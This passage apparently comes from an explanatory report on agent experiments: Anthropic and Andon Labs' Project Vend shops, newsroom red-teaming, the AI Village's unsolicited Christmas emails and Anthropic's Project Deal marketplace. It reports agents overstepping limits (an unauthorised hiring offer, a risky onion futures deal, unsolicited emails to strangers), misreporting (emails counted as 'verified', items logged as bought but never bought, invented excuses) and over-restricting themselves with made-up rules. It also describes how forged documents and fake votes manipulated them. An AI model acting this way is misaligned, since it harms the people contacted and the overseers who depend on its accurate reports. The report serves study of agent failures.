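Several of these changes address specific failures in the first phase. Showing the agent what items cost addresses its sale of tungsten cubes at a loss, and payment links address its failure to take up offers like the $100 for Irn-Bru.

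Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled conversations. In the first version, a single agent might have to switch between ten open Slack threads, Backlund told Latent Space. The new version ran several branches of the same agent, each handling its own thread. The branches shared some memory, so customers still felt they were talking to one Claudius.

Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. Claudius still had no payment interface, so it had to go through a person for every purchase. Anthropic also added no new defences against manipulation, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that screen messages for attempts to trick a model. The second phase therefore tested whether a better model with better tools would resist trickery on its own.

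### A shop that mostly stopped losing money

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, may have contributed to those profits, but Anthropic doesn't say when the shop switched to it.

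The chart combines all the locations, and Anthropic does not explain which costs it subtracted. People still did a great deal of the work. Andon Labs kept the San Francisco shelves stocked, and two others did the same in New York and London. Staff also had to rescue the agents from bad deals. If the profits leave out this labour and the cost of running the models, the shop may have been further from covering its costs than the chart suggests. Anthropic joked that a cynic might question expanding abroad when the business couldn't reliably profit on its most popular items.

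Claudius had been getting many requests for branded goods, so Andon Labs built an agent called Clothius to design and order them. Its bestseller was an Anthropic stress ball, on which the shop made a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder. Hats with the shop's own name, "Vendings and Stuff", lost 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were priced so low. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself.

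### The CEO who usually said yes

Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that they added a CEO agent, named Seymour Cash, because Claudius focused too little on money. They instructed the new agent as forcefully as they could to put profit first. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the two agents.

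After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

Meanwhile, Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of 25% for every 10 refunds, on items of equal price, cutting the discounts to 20 would have saved the price of 20 items. Raising the refunds to 30 would have cost the same amount, cancelling the saving.

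Anthropic published percentages rather than counts, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Some refunds were presumably owed because an order had gone wrong, and a shop with more machines would issue more refunds anyway. Still, Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite Seymour.

One of Seymour's messages to Claudius shows how little discipline it provided. The message praised a day's revenue of $408.75 and ended by telling Claudius to build the empire. It also got the remaining sales target wrong. Sales so far were $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, which leaves $12,350.80 to go, but Seymour gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. It may have mixed sales figures from two different moments. The error was small, but Seymour's job was to watch the money, and ordinary software does this subtraction correctly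 every time.

The same message banned any price with a margin below 50%, so each item had to sell for at least twice its cost. If the stress ball's margin was in the forties, as The Decoder's description suggests, even the shop's most popular product was priced too low.

Backlund described to Latent Space how Seymour's strictness wore off. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour would agree to an exception, and after enough exchanges the two held the same view. Petersson suspects the cause was the same assistant training that he blames for Claudius's early generosity. He guesses that when the two agents talked for hours, their context windows filled up with each other's messages instead of news from outside, and they went back to the habits of their training. This explanation fits the record of approvals better than the idea that Seymour lacked clear orders.

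Some mornings the team found that the agents had been talking all night. In one exchange, Seymour celebrated "eternal transcendence" and claimed that 12 hours and 47 minutes of work had taken the business from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents, although the shop had machines on only two. Claudius replied with congratulations and a list of achievements, including 27 notes about the journey. Anthropic compares this with a pattern it reported when it released the Claude 4 models, in which copies of Claude left to talk to one another drift towards spiritual themes. More aggressive instructions eventually stopped the habit.

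Seymour became more useful with later models. By 2026, Backlund said, it was running new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and needed less supervision on prices. By then, both agents could also buy from Amazon. Seymour once told Claudius that it would handle a purchase itself, but Claudius had already begun to check out and read the message only after paying. Seymour replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders.

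### Why Anthropic credits the procedures

Anthropic thinks a simple rule helped more than the CEO did. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, it had instructions to check both with its research tools before replying. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering bureaucracy, because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

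This makes sense for an agent that had gone back to discount codes within days of abolishing them, because the scaffold can give the model a standing instruction every time. The procedure also brought in outside information, such as a supplier's actual price, which could show that Claudius's guess was wrong. Seymour could offer only a second opinion from the same underlying model, which had many of the same blind spots.

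Clothius had design tools, which Claudius lacked, and a separate job. Anthropic partly attributes Clothius's success to this division of work, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Seymour's job, by contrast, was to second-guess Claudius's decisions.

The explanation is plausible, but it is the judgement of the people who ran the shop. The models, tools, instructions and customers all changed in overlapping months, so their effects can't be separated using the profit figures. Anthropic says that better instructions reduced unwise discounts and that employees were tiring of asking for them. Either could account for part of the 80% fall in discounts that followed Seymour's arrival. The organisers had machines in three cities and could have given one city a CEO and left another without, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

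### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius about agreeing in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January, a request no checklist covered. Seymour proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the middle of its wholesale estimates of $0.50 to $0.80, for a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January rather than from the shop, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and $0.65.

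If the January price is *p* dollars a pound, the shop owes the engineer 400 × (*p* − 0.65) dollars. When the result is negative, the engineer owes the shop.

| January price per pound | Engineer pays for the onions | Settlement | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays the shop $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays the engineer $60 | $260 |
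| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays the engineer $260 | $260 |

The engineer would pay $260 whatever onions cost, so the shop would carry all the risk without charging for it. The shop could gain at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit. At $3.15 a pound it would have lost $1,000, the amount it had when it first opened. A trader could cover this risk by buying the onions in advance, but Seymour's terms included no such purchase. Seymour nevertheless called the idea brilliant and suggested using it for other bulk goods.

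Another employee stopped the deal by telling the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Seymour cancelled the plan and apologised for overreaching.

The ban on onion futures, which are contracts to buy or sell onions at a later date, goes back to a market scandal. According to a history published by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, the price of onions for March 1956 fell from nearly $2 for a 50-pound bag to 15 cents on the last trading day. The authorities accused two traders and a produce company of manipulating the market, and an official later found that they had succeeded in pushing the price down. Congress held hearings after the complaint and two years later banned onion futures, a ban that is still in force.

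Anthropic writes that the Act bans contracts of exactly this nature, but the law is narrower. The text on govinfo, the government publications site, forbids contracts for future delivery made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an exchange. A private agreement in an office Slack channel does not obviously qualify. Other American rules cover private bets on prices, so cancelling was still sensible. But neither agent seems to have looked up the law before agreeing to the contract, and Seymour then dropped it on a colleague's word. That colleague was trying to help, but other people later told the agents about rules that did not exist, and the agents believed them too.

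### A $10 security officer and a disputed election

Claudius also tried to hire a security officer after a member of Anthropic's education team reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. It first asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the team member the job at $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire people and that the offer was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down and added that the CEO would have had to approve the hire anyway. That approval would have been a weak safeguard, since the CEO, Seymour, had drafted the onion contract.

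Accounts differ on how Seymour became CEO. Claudius was to hold a staff vote on a name for the new CEO agent. In Anthropic's version, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should be CEO, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

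Petersson told Latent Space that the man who won had deliberately persuaded Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO, then got his friends to vote for him. Petersson remembers him resigning the next day and does not mention the organisers stepping in. The two accounts could both be true if Mihir gave up the post when the overseers acted. Anthropic's written account is safer to rely on for who ended his time as CEO, because Petersson was telling a funny story from memory.

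In both versions, Claudius did not check the votes. Petersson recalls that at an earlier stage an employee claimed Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had agreed that every Apple worker backed the employee's suggested name. Claudius credited the name with 164,000 votes. An online form that accepted one answer from each Anthropic account would have prevented this without a more sceptical model.

Employees tried many other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell at a profit, and others got Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. Anthropic treated this as red teaming, since harmless pranks could reveal weaknesses that would matter in a real business. In the three larger incidents, people who knew about the experiment noticed the problem and stopped it, which a shop serving strangers could not count on.

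### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

The tricks became less frequent after many months, as staff got used to an AI-run shop in the office. So Anthropic took the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let reporters test the set-ups from both phases. Wilkins retold the newspaper's story for Futurism in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*.

Claudius again started with $1,000, took requests on Slack and had instructions much like those of the first shop. At first a person approved its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself. This was more freedom than Anthropic describes giving it in its own offices.

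At first, Claudius resisted some requests, telling one journalist that it would not order PlayStation 5 consoles under any conditions. It became easier to persuade after the Slack channel opened to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used 140 prompts to persuade it to hold the "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", a two-hour event on a Monday when everything in the machine would be free. Claudius advertised it as an economic experiment in supply and demand without prices.

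Another journalist then convinced Claudius that charging for goods at any time violated the newspaper's policy, and prices dropped to zero again. Others persuaded it to order bottles of wine, a live betta fish and the PlayStation 5 it had said it would not buy.

A console costs several hundred dollars, far above the $80 limit, and Wilkins doesn't explain how the order went ahead. The limit may have changed. If it still applied, a person must have approved or placed the order. Human approval protects a business only if the approver wants to protect it, and a newsroom testing an AI shopkeeper has reasons to let a funny purchase through.

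The second set-up's main addition was Seymour, which stopped the free promotion and said it would wait for sales. Long returned with forged documents that appeared to show the company's board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit vending. Seymour resisted for a while, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

The forgery worked because the agents knew of Seymour's authority and the board's only through text in a conversation. A human manager could have called a board member to check the document. Neither Wilkins nor Anthropic mentions any separate way for the agents to confirm who was in charge, and more instructions about profit would not have given them one. Claudius had no better way to check the claim about the newspaper's policy.

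The experiment ended after three weeks with Claudius about $1,000 in debt, Wilkins reports. Claudius had started with $1,000, so if that was its final balance, it lost about $2,000. Wilkins describes the two set-ups together, so his account does not show how much each lost. Adding Seymour was some improvement on Claudius working alone, because somebody had to forge documents to get past Seymour, but the customers still got their free goods.

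Wilkins quotes Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, calling the result "enormous progress", but concludes that an AI agent making anybody a lot of money remains a fantasy. The office shop had become much better at finding and pricing goods, which partly supports Graham's view, though there was little sign of this improvement in the newsroom. Wilkins generalises from a test in which the agents had no special defences and the customers were trying to make them fail.

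### Friendly customers and hostile ones

Anthropic's own employees had also tried to trick Claudius, especially at first. By the autumn, however, the novelty had worn off, and many of them were ordinary customers who wanted a drink or a stress ball. They also warned the agents about the onion law and the minimum wage, whereas the journalists invented rules of their own. The journalists were new to the experiment, had three weeks with it and could get a good story out of a spectacular failure.

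The Wall Street Journal test differed from Anthropic's office shop in both its hostile customers and its agent's greater spending power. Anthropic's staff would have found it harder to get a console because their agent could buy nothing by itself. The office shop also ran for months, so the organisers could correct its instructions after each mistake.

Even so, hostile customers can greatly reduce a shop's profit. At a margin of 40%, a $3 drink earns the shop $1.20, so giving away a $500 console uses up the profit on more than 400 drinks. An agent can therefore deal correctly with almost every customer and still lose money if a few persistent people talk it into one expensive decision. The office's profitable weeks are good evidence about routine trade but provide little evidence about that risk.

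Anthropic again suspected that the cause was the models' training to be helpful. Seymour's record somewhat supports this, since strong instructions to be ruthless did not hold for long. But helpfulness alone doesn't explain why the forged documents worked, because even a perfectly selfish manager might have obeyed if it believed the board had suspended it.

Petersson gave Lichtenberg a more positive summary in June 2026. He said the vending machine was doing so well after six months that it became a little boring, and that after a year he didn't think humans could do much better. He still had no human shopkeeper to compare it with. His six-month mark falls in late 2025, close to the newspaper's experiment, but he seems to have meant the office shop.

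By then Andon Labs had tried again with journalists. Before a Fortune conference, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters could order supplies for the event through a newer agent called Vendo, and they immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a fake letter that one editor had used Claude to write on hotel notepaper, which named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as official. Vendo had far less trouble with forgery than Seymour, although one letter from one editor is a much weaker attack than three weeks of pressure from a newsroom.

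Vendo had more difficulty with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson said that the agent was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Andon Labs had tried to solve the same problem in Project Vend by splitting Claudius into branches.

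A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a person, and it refused. The employee was a customer, so refusing may have been correct. The agent would need to obey the same request from an operator, but the reported test did not cover that case.

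## Christmas 2025: thank-you emails to strangers and the approval rule that followed

On 22 December 2025, Binksmith gave the AI Village's ten agents the goal of doing as many random acts of kindness as they could during Christmas week, for a variety of people. An act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. By 26 December, one recipient was publicly furious, others had complained, and Binksmith had forbidden the agents to email anyone who had not written to them first.

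### How an agent found Rob Pike's address

Rob Pike is a software engineer who helped create the programming language Go, the operating system Plan 9 and UTF-8, the most widely used way of encoding text on the internet. He had no connection to the Village, but on 25 December Claude Opus 4.5 chose him as the day's third recipient of a thank-you email.

The day before, Opus had learned a trick for finding email addresses, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Programmers share code on the website GitHub as recorded changes, called commits, and each record includes an email address for its author. A programmer can hide the address on their profile, but anyone who adds ".patch" to a commit's web address can see the raw record, including the email address. Opus did this with a commit to Go's own code and found an address for Pike.

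Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened next from transcripts that the Village's website loads into a visitor's browser. Opus used the ordinary Gmail page, and its sessions kept ending before it had finished. By 10:37 a.m. California time it had typed only the recipient's address. It had added the subject line by 10:39 and the six paragraphs of the message by 10:42. In a fourth session it clicked "send", saw its Sent folder grow from 58 messages to 59, recorded the act of kindness as complete, and began looking for a fourth recipient.

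In the email, Opus 4.5 thanked Pike for his software and books and praised him for showing that good solutions often come from removing complexity. A notice at the end said that the sender was an AI system and that the Village publishes conversations with it. Most of the agents' emails to charities that autumn had contained false claims, but this one seems to have been accurate. The agents had also invented most of the addresses they wrote to in the autumn, so many of those emails reached no one. Opus 4.5 was more capable, and its email reached Pike.

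Pike shared the email on the social network Bluesky with a stream of abuse and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Much of his anger was about the AI industry in general, which no rule about the Village's emails could address. He objected to the trillions spent on equipment that can't be recycled and to the harm he thinks AI does to society, and he found it insulting that such a machine should thank him for simpler software.

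### How many emails the agents sent

AI Digest's page on the goal gives several counts, which cover different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the page's summary, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain mistakes.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 11 and 24 | Emails from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku on 22 December |
| 12, 14 and 31 | Emails from Opus, Claude Sonnet and Haiku on 23 December |
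| 118 | "Verified" acts of kindness over the first three days |
| 157 | Acts of kindness by the end of 25 December |
| "Hundreds" | Unsolicited thank-you emails over the whole goal, in the page's headline |

The individual counts add up to 92 emails in two days, which is roughly consistent with 118 acts after three. But 157 acts in four days is short of "hundreds", unless the tally missed some agents' emails. Some acts may not have been emails to strangers, since in one message on the page an agent celebrates having thanked all nine of its teammates. The agents probably sent more than a hundred emails to people outside the Village, but there is little evidence of a much higher number. The figure of about 300 emails, which Willison quotes in the same article, is for emails sent in the autumn.

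The agents also used "verified" to mean only that an email had been sent. Their procedure, which they named Law M, checked that Gmail reported a message as sent and that it appeared in the Sent folder. Binksmith had asked for proof that somebody appreciated the email, and by that standard the page reports one confirmed success, a warm reply from a woman who runs a chair-caning business in Canada. In the autumn, Haiku had similarly counted emails as delivered because none had bounced.

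The goal gave the agents a reason to contact strangers. The agents needed a variety of people to confirm that they were grateful, but viewers could no longer post in the chat. The agents had to reach people another way, and each had a Gmail account. Tekofsky later wrote that the spam happened without human prompting. This is true in that nobody suggested sending emails, but the organisers had asked for as many acts as possible. The agents had other options, and some answered viewers' requests or offered technical support, which people had at least asked for.

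### The other recipients and their complaints

Opus began with Denis Pushkarev, who maintains core-js, a free code library that many websites depend on. On Christmas morning, before writing to Pike, it emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, both designers of widely used programming languages. Haiku's list included Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Geoffrey Hinton. Sonnet wrote to craft bloggers. GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and put "no reply needed" in the subject line, which was considerate but made the confirmation Binksmith wanted less likely.

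Dan Abramov, a software developer, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. Van Rossum replied only "Stop." Rich Hickey published a scathing response, *Thanks AI!*, to a Christmas email that praised his programming language, Clojure, and was signed "Claude Haiku 4.5". The part he quotes doesn't mention the Village, but Haiku was sending emails of this kind that week.

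According to AI Digest's headline, the agents changed course after the complaints, which its timeline says they discovered at 18:10 UTC on 25 December. That date is probably wrong. Opus's own log shows that it emailed van Rossum at 18:28 that day, so his reply must have come later, unless he was answering an earlier message. The timeline also includes an agent's finding that the complaints justified "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced at 18:00 on 26 December. The agents therefore probably read the complaints at 18:10 on 26 December, ten minutes after the ban. If so, an order from the organisers stopped the emails, and nobody knows whether the complaints would have been enough.

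### Willison's objection

Willison had read Tekofsky's article about the false claims in the autumn emails and thought it missed the point. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and objected instead to letting them send unsolicited email to people without human review. He wrote that AI agents can never have true agency, and that the choice to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

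A reader can reject the claim about agency and still accept the objection. Companies have long used software to send automatic emails, but a person chooses the list and the wording and can be blamed for both. At Christmas, Binksmith chose a goal and Opus chose Pike, so no person decided to email him. The email to Pike also shows that Willison's objection differs from Tekofsky's concern. The message was accurate, polite and labelled as coming from an AI system, and it still made him furious.

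Willison also criticised the signature, which gave the sender's name as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". He had seen people online who were outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, though Anthropic had nothing to do with running the experiment. The signature did mention the AI Village and link to its website, but Claude is better known, so some readers assumed Anthropic was responsible. Leaving out the model's name would have made the emails less open about their origin. Putting the organisation first, with the name of a person to complain to, would have told recipients who was responsible.

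### Binksmith's reply

Binksmith replied on Twitter, and Willison added the reply to his article. Binksmith wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not really worked out what to do about it. He said the agents have accounts because the Village is meant to find out how well they can do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and those tasks require contact with the world. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. But he said people had reacted more negatively than the team expected, and conceded that it should probably have changed the instructions sooner, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, an unimpressed Hawking also quotes Binksmith as saying that it is generally valuable to observe how agents approach open-ended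 goals.

Binksmith is right about the time wasted if one only adds up the minutes. If all 157 acts were emails and each took a minute to read, the recipients would have lost a little over two and a half hours between them. But Opus sent its three Christmas emails about a quarter of an hour apart without anyone having to think about them. Any number of organisations could do the same, and each could truthfully say that its share of the nuisance was small. Reading time also doesn't account for Pike and Hickey's objection to being thanked by something that, in their view, could not mean it.

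The argument about real accounts is stronger, since without them the agents could not have sold T-shirts or found a host for their event in the park. But it justifies giving the agents email, and Willison was asking for a person to check what they sent to strangers. With that check, the organisers would still have learned whom Opus wanted to thank and what it planned to write. The work of reviewing the emails would have moved from the recipients to the organisers' staff. At two minutes each, reviewing 157 emails takes more than five hours, a lot for a team that normally sends the agents only a handful of messages a week.

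"Until recently" is the weakest part of the reply. The agents had begun emailing charities two months earlier, and Tekofsky had published her article about the emails on 21 November, a month before Binksmith set a goal that required strangers to respond. In the team's defence, most of the autumn emails had gone to addresses that did not exist, and only one charity had sent a real answer. Tekofsky wrote in February 2026 that the team could have foreseen all of the year's incidents, but that it is hard to predict how severe a failure will be or what form it will take.

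Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) is sympathetic to Pike but points out that he designed one of the first programs to post machine-made text among unsuspecting people. More than four decades ago, he and two colleagues created Mark V. Shaney, an invented member of a discussion group for single people on Usenet, an early network of online forums. The program learned from other members' posts which words tended to follow each pair of words, and used these patterns to generate new posts. Many readers took it for a person. The Village's emails were more honest because they disclosed that they came from an AI, but a personal message to an address its owner may have tried to hide is harder to ignore than a post in a public forum.

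### From a ban to an approval tool

As a first fix, on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents in the chat not to send unsolicited emails, and the team added the same rule to the agents' prompt. Unlike a chat message, a rule in the prompt can't drop out of the agents' context window.

The agents accepted the rule and turned to helping open-source projects. This would have meant sending strangers pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers have to read and then accept or refuse. The plan complied with the rule about email but would still have taken up strangers' time. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, Binksmith added a second, forbidding pull requests and comments on GitHub.

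The agents spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent. Then a man who had earlier contacted Opus for an interview suggested a website where people could ask for help, and within hours the agents had built a form with tick-boxes for consent. They asked Binksmith to approve it and had no answer by the end of the day. The summary on AI Digest's page presents all this as impressive. The agents were quick and stopped when told to, but they wrote their guide after somebody had explained the problem to them, so it doesn't show that they would notice the next problem unaided.

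On 14 April 2026, the organisers gave the agents a tool for requesting approval. Binksmith explains that an agent must use it before contacting a real person or posting on a website meant for people. The agent submits the recipient and the text, and the organisers approve or refuse the message based on whether it would provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the tool because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it at all.

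The test is easy to apply to the Christmas emails, since Pike gained nothing from a list of his own achievements. It would be harder to apply to the autumn emails about the benefits screener, a working website that might well have helped a charity's clients. The worst fault in those emails was the false claim that Heifer International had endorsed the screener. To catch it, an organiser reading the request would have had to know, or check, that Heifer had declined.

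### Why closing the accounts would not have been enough

Willison at first thought an instruction was a poor solution when Sage could disable the agents' email. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for a free email account elsewhere, and that only an instruction not to write to people could stop it. The events of 26 December support this, since the agents moved from email to GitHub within minutes. Closing the email accounts would also have done a good deal of damage, because the agents use them to sign in to other services.

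The approval tool has the same weakness as an instruction, because it doesn't physically block anything. If the organisers refuse a request, the agent is instructed in its prompt not to go ahead, but it could still send the message. Binksmith gives no figures for how many requests the team refuses or how often an agent skips the tool, so the only evidence of how well it works is his team's impression. A real barrier would have to cover every website where an agent could write something, and it would stop agents from attempting most of what the Village exists to test.

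One of the rule's two deliberate exceptions lets agents reply without approval to people who have contacted them. This is reasonable, since those people chose to write, but nobody reviews what the agents tell them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread a refusal that Heifer had emailed. The approval tool would not have prevented that mistake, but it would have given the organisers a chance to stop the emails that followed.

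The agents are also allowed to contact AI agents outside the Village, and in spring 2026 they sent them a very large number of messages. On ClawPrint, a blogging site meant for agents to talk to one another, Tekofsky found 37 writers and 187,460 comments, all but 190 of them by Claude Opus. The exception for AI recipients rests on the assumption that such messages don't burden any people, but somebody presumably runs and pays for the site, and human readers would have had trouble finding the comments by anyone else.

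### The second fundraiser

Binksmith marked the Village's first anniversary on 2 April 2026 by giving the agents their original goal again, which was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could. Only the newest models took part, so that the group would resemble the four agents of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the work, and two more agents joined near the end. The group chose Doctors Without Borders.

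They raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, shows $505 from 16 supporters against a target of $5,000. The other donor may have given through the charity's own website, which the agents also advertised, or after the page was copied. The 2025 agents had raised $1,984, nearly four times as much, but much had changed between the two fundraisers.

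| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Length | 38 days | 23 days |
| Running time listed by AI Digest | 66 hours | 93 hours |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited messages to people | Allowed | Restricted, with an approval tool from 14 April |
| Promotion aimed mainly at | People | Other AI agents |
| Twitter followers | Hundreds | About ten |

The new limits slowed the agents down. On the approval tool's first day, a bug lost every request they made, and Tekofsky fixed it the next day. AI Digest's summary describes approvals as slow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the team had submitted several proposals for posts on sites such as Reddit and the Effective Altruism Forum and was waiting for answers. The agents could still do some things while they waited, including publishing that update on a site for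 programmers.

But the fundraiser was already far behind when the tool arrived. The agents had raised $300 in the 12 days up to then, and they raised $210 in the remaining 11. The December ban on unsolicited messages covered the earlier period, so the timing doesn't fully rule out the restrictions as a cause. A better reason to doubt that the restrictions explain much is that the 2025 donations came mainly from people watching the Village, who didn't need an unsolicited message to learn about the campaign.

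Tekofsky mainly blames the smaller audience, which she attributes to the closed chat and the fading novelty of AI fundraisers. The agents also sent most of their appeals to other AI systems, which were unlikely to donate, because they had just spent a week talking to agents online and kept doing it. The exception in the outreach rule may have encouraged this, since agents were the only audience they could contact without waiting for permission.

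The agents also had the wrong target. Until 14 April, when Binksmith told them the real total, they thought the first fundraiser had raised $232, a figure from an old page of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and they were pleased to have beaten it. They had less reason to try something new because they believed they had already broken the record, though nobody can say how much money the error cost.

The agents were more capable than their predecessors and produced a 29-page campaign website, two videos, a trivia quiz and a memory game about delivering medical supplies. People still helped, even though the chat was closed. One supporter told GPT-5.4 that it could create its own YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person objected to a tool on the website that generated thank-you letters for donors, saying it felt a bit like lying because the thanks were not personal and did not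 come from the agents. The agents then changed the tool.

Several of these differences probably lowered the total, but each fundraiser happened only once, so no one can tell how much of the $1,474 drop came from each. Tekofsky doesn't try to, and she compares the Village to anthropology in a real village, where a researcher can watch what happens but can't repeat the year.

### Agents that stopped writing to anyone

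By the summer of 2026, the organisers were seeing the opposite problem. The Village's GPT-5.6 agents had begun limiting their own outreach more strictly than their instructions did. One of them, Luna, filled its notes with rules it had made up about not messaging or bothering people. Its goal at the time was to reach out to other AI agents, which the organisers allow without approval.

The notes may have made this worse, since a rule that an agent writes down after one cautious decision reappears in every later session looking like an instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro had convinced itself in a similar way that its computer was broken. But neither the notes nor the organisers' rule can be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus kept notes in the same system, had the same permission to write to other agents, and had posted 187,270 comments.

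## 2026: an employee marketplace, AI-run shops and a village of volunteers

Project Vend and the AI Village each had no parallel version for comparison, so their organisers could rarely tell what had caused a result. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that allowed such comparisons, a marketplace in its San Francisco office where copies of Claude bought and sold employees' belongings for them. In spring 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a shop and a café open to the public. That June, a month-long gathering in California offered its residents personal agents.

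### Four markets at once

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees volunteered to let Claude trade for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and afterwards Anthropic gave each person gift cards worth $100 plus what they had earned, minus what they had spent.

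The market ran on Slack for a week. Software called on the agents in random order, and an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal without checking with its owner. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, including a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog made up a story about moving house to explain a late reply. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

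Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four, an all-Opus version, led to real exchanges. The participants didn't know which version was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

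This design can support a comparison between models that Project Vend could not, because the office shop's models, tools and customers all changed together. In Project Deal, Anthropic assigned the weaker model at random. Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare how the same person, selling the same goods, did with each model. It also had 782 deals to analyze across the four versions, rather than a single shop balance.

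### What the weaker model cost its owners

The table lists the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two models were equally good. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
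| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so a difference of $2.50 matters. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The average person sold nearly three items and bought nearly three in each version of the market, so having Haiku cost them about $15 in worse prices, not counting the deals it missed.

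The price figures are less certain than the number of deals. People were assigned a model at random, but the agents chose which items to pursue, and Anthropic admits that the estimate may be too high if Opus was better at finding bargains. The figures also come from a market where only some people had the better agent. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, against $18.63 between two Opus agents, so part of what Opus earned came from the other side of the deal. That part of the gain would disappear if everyone upgraded.

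The owners' bargaining instructions made little difference. People who told Claude to negotiate hard sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also set much higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect of the instruction was no longer significant. Buyers who told Claude to negotiate hard didn't pay less either.

### Whether anybody noticed

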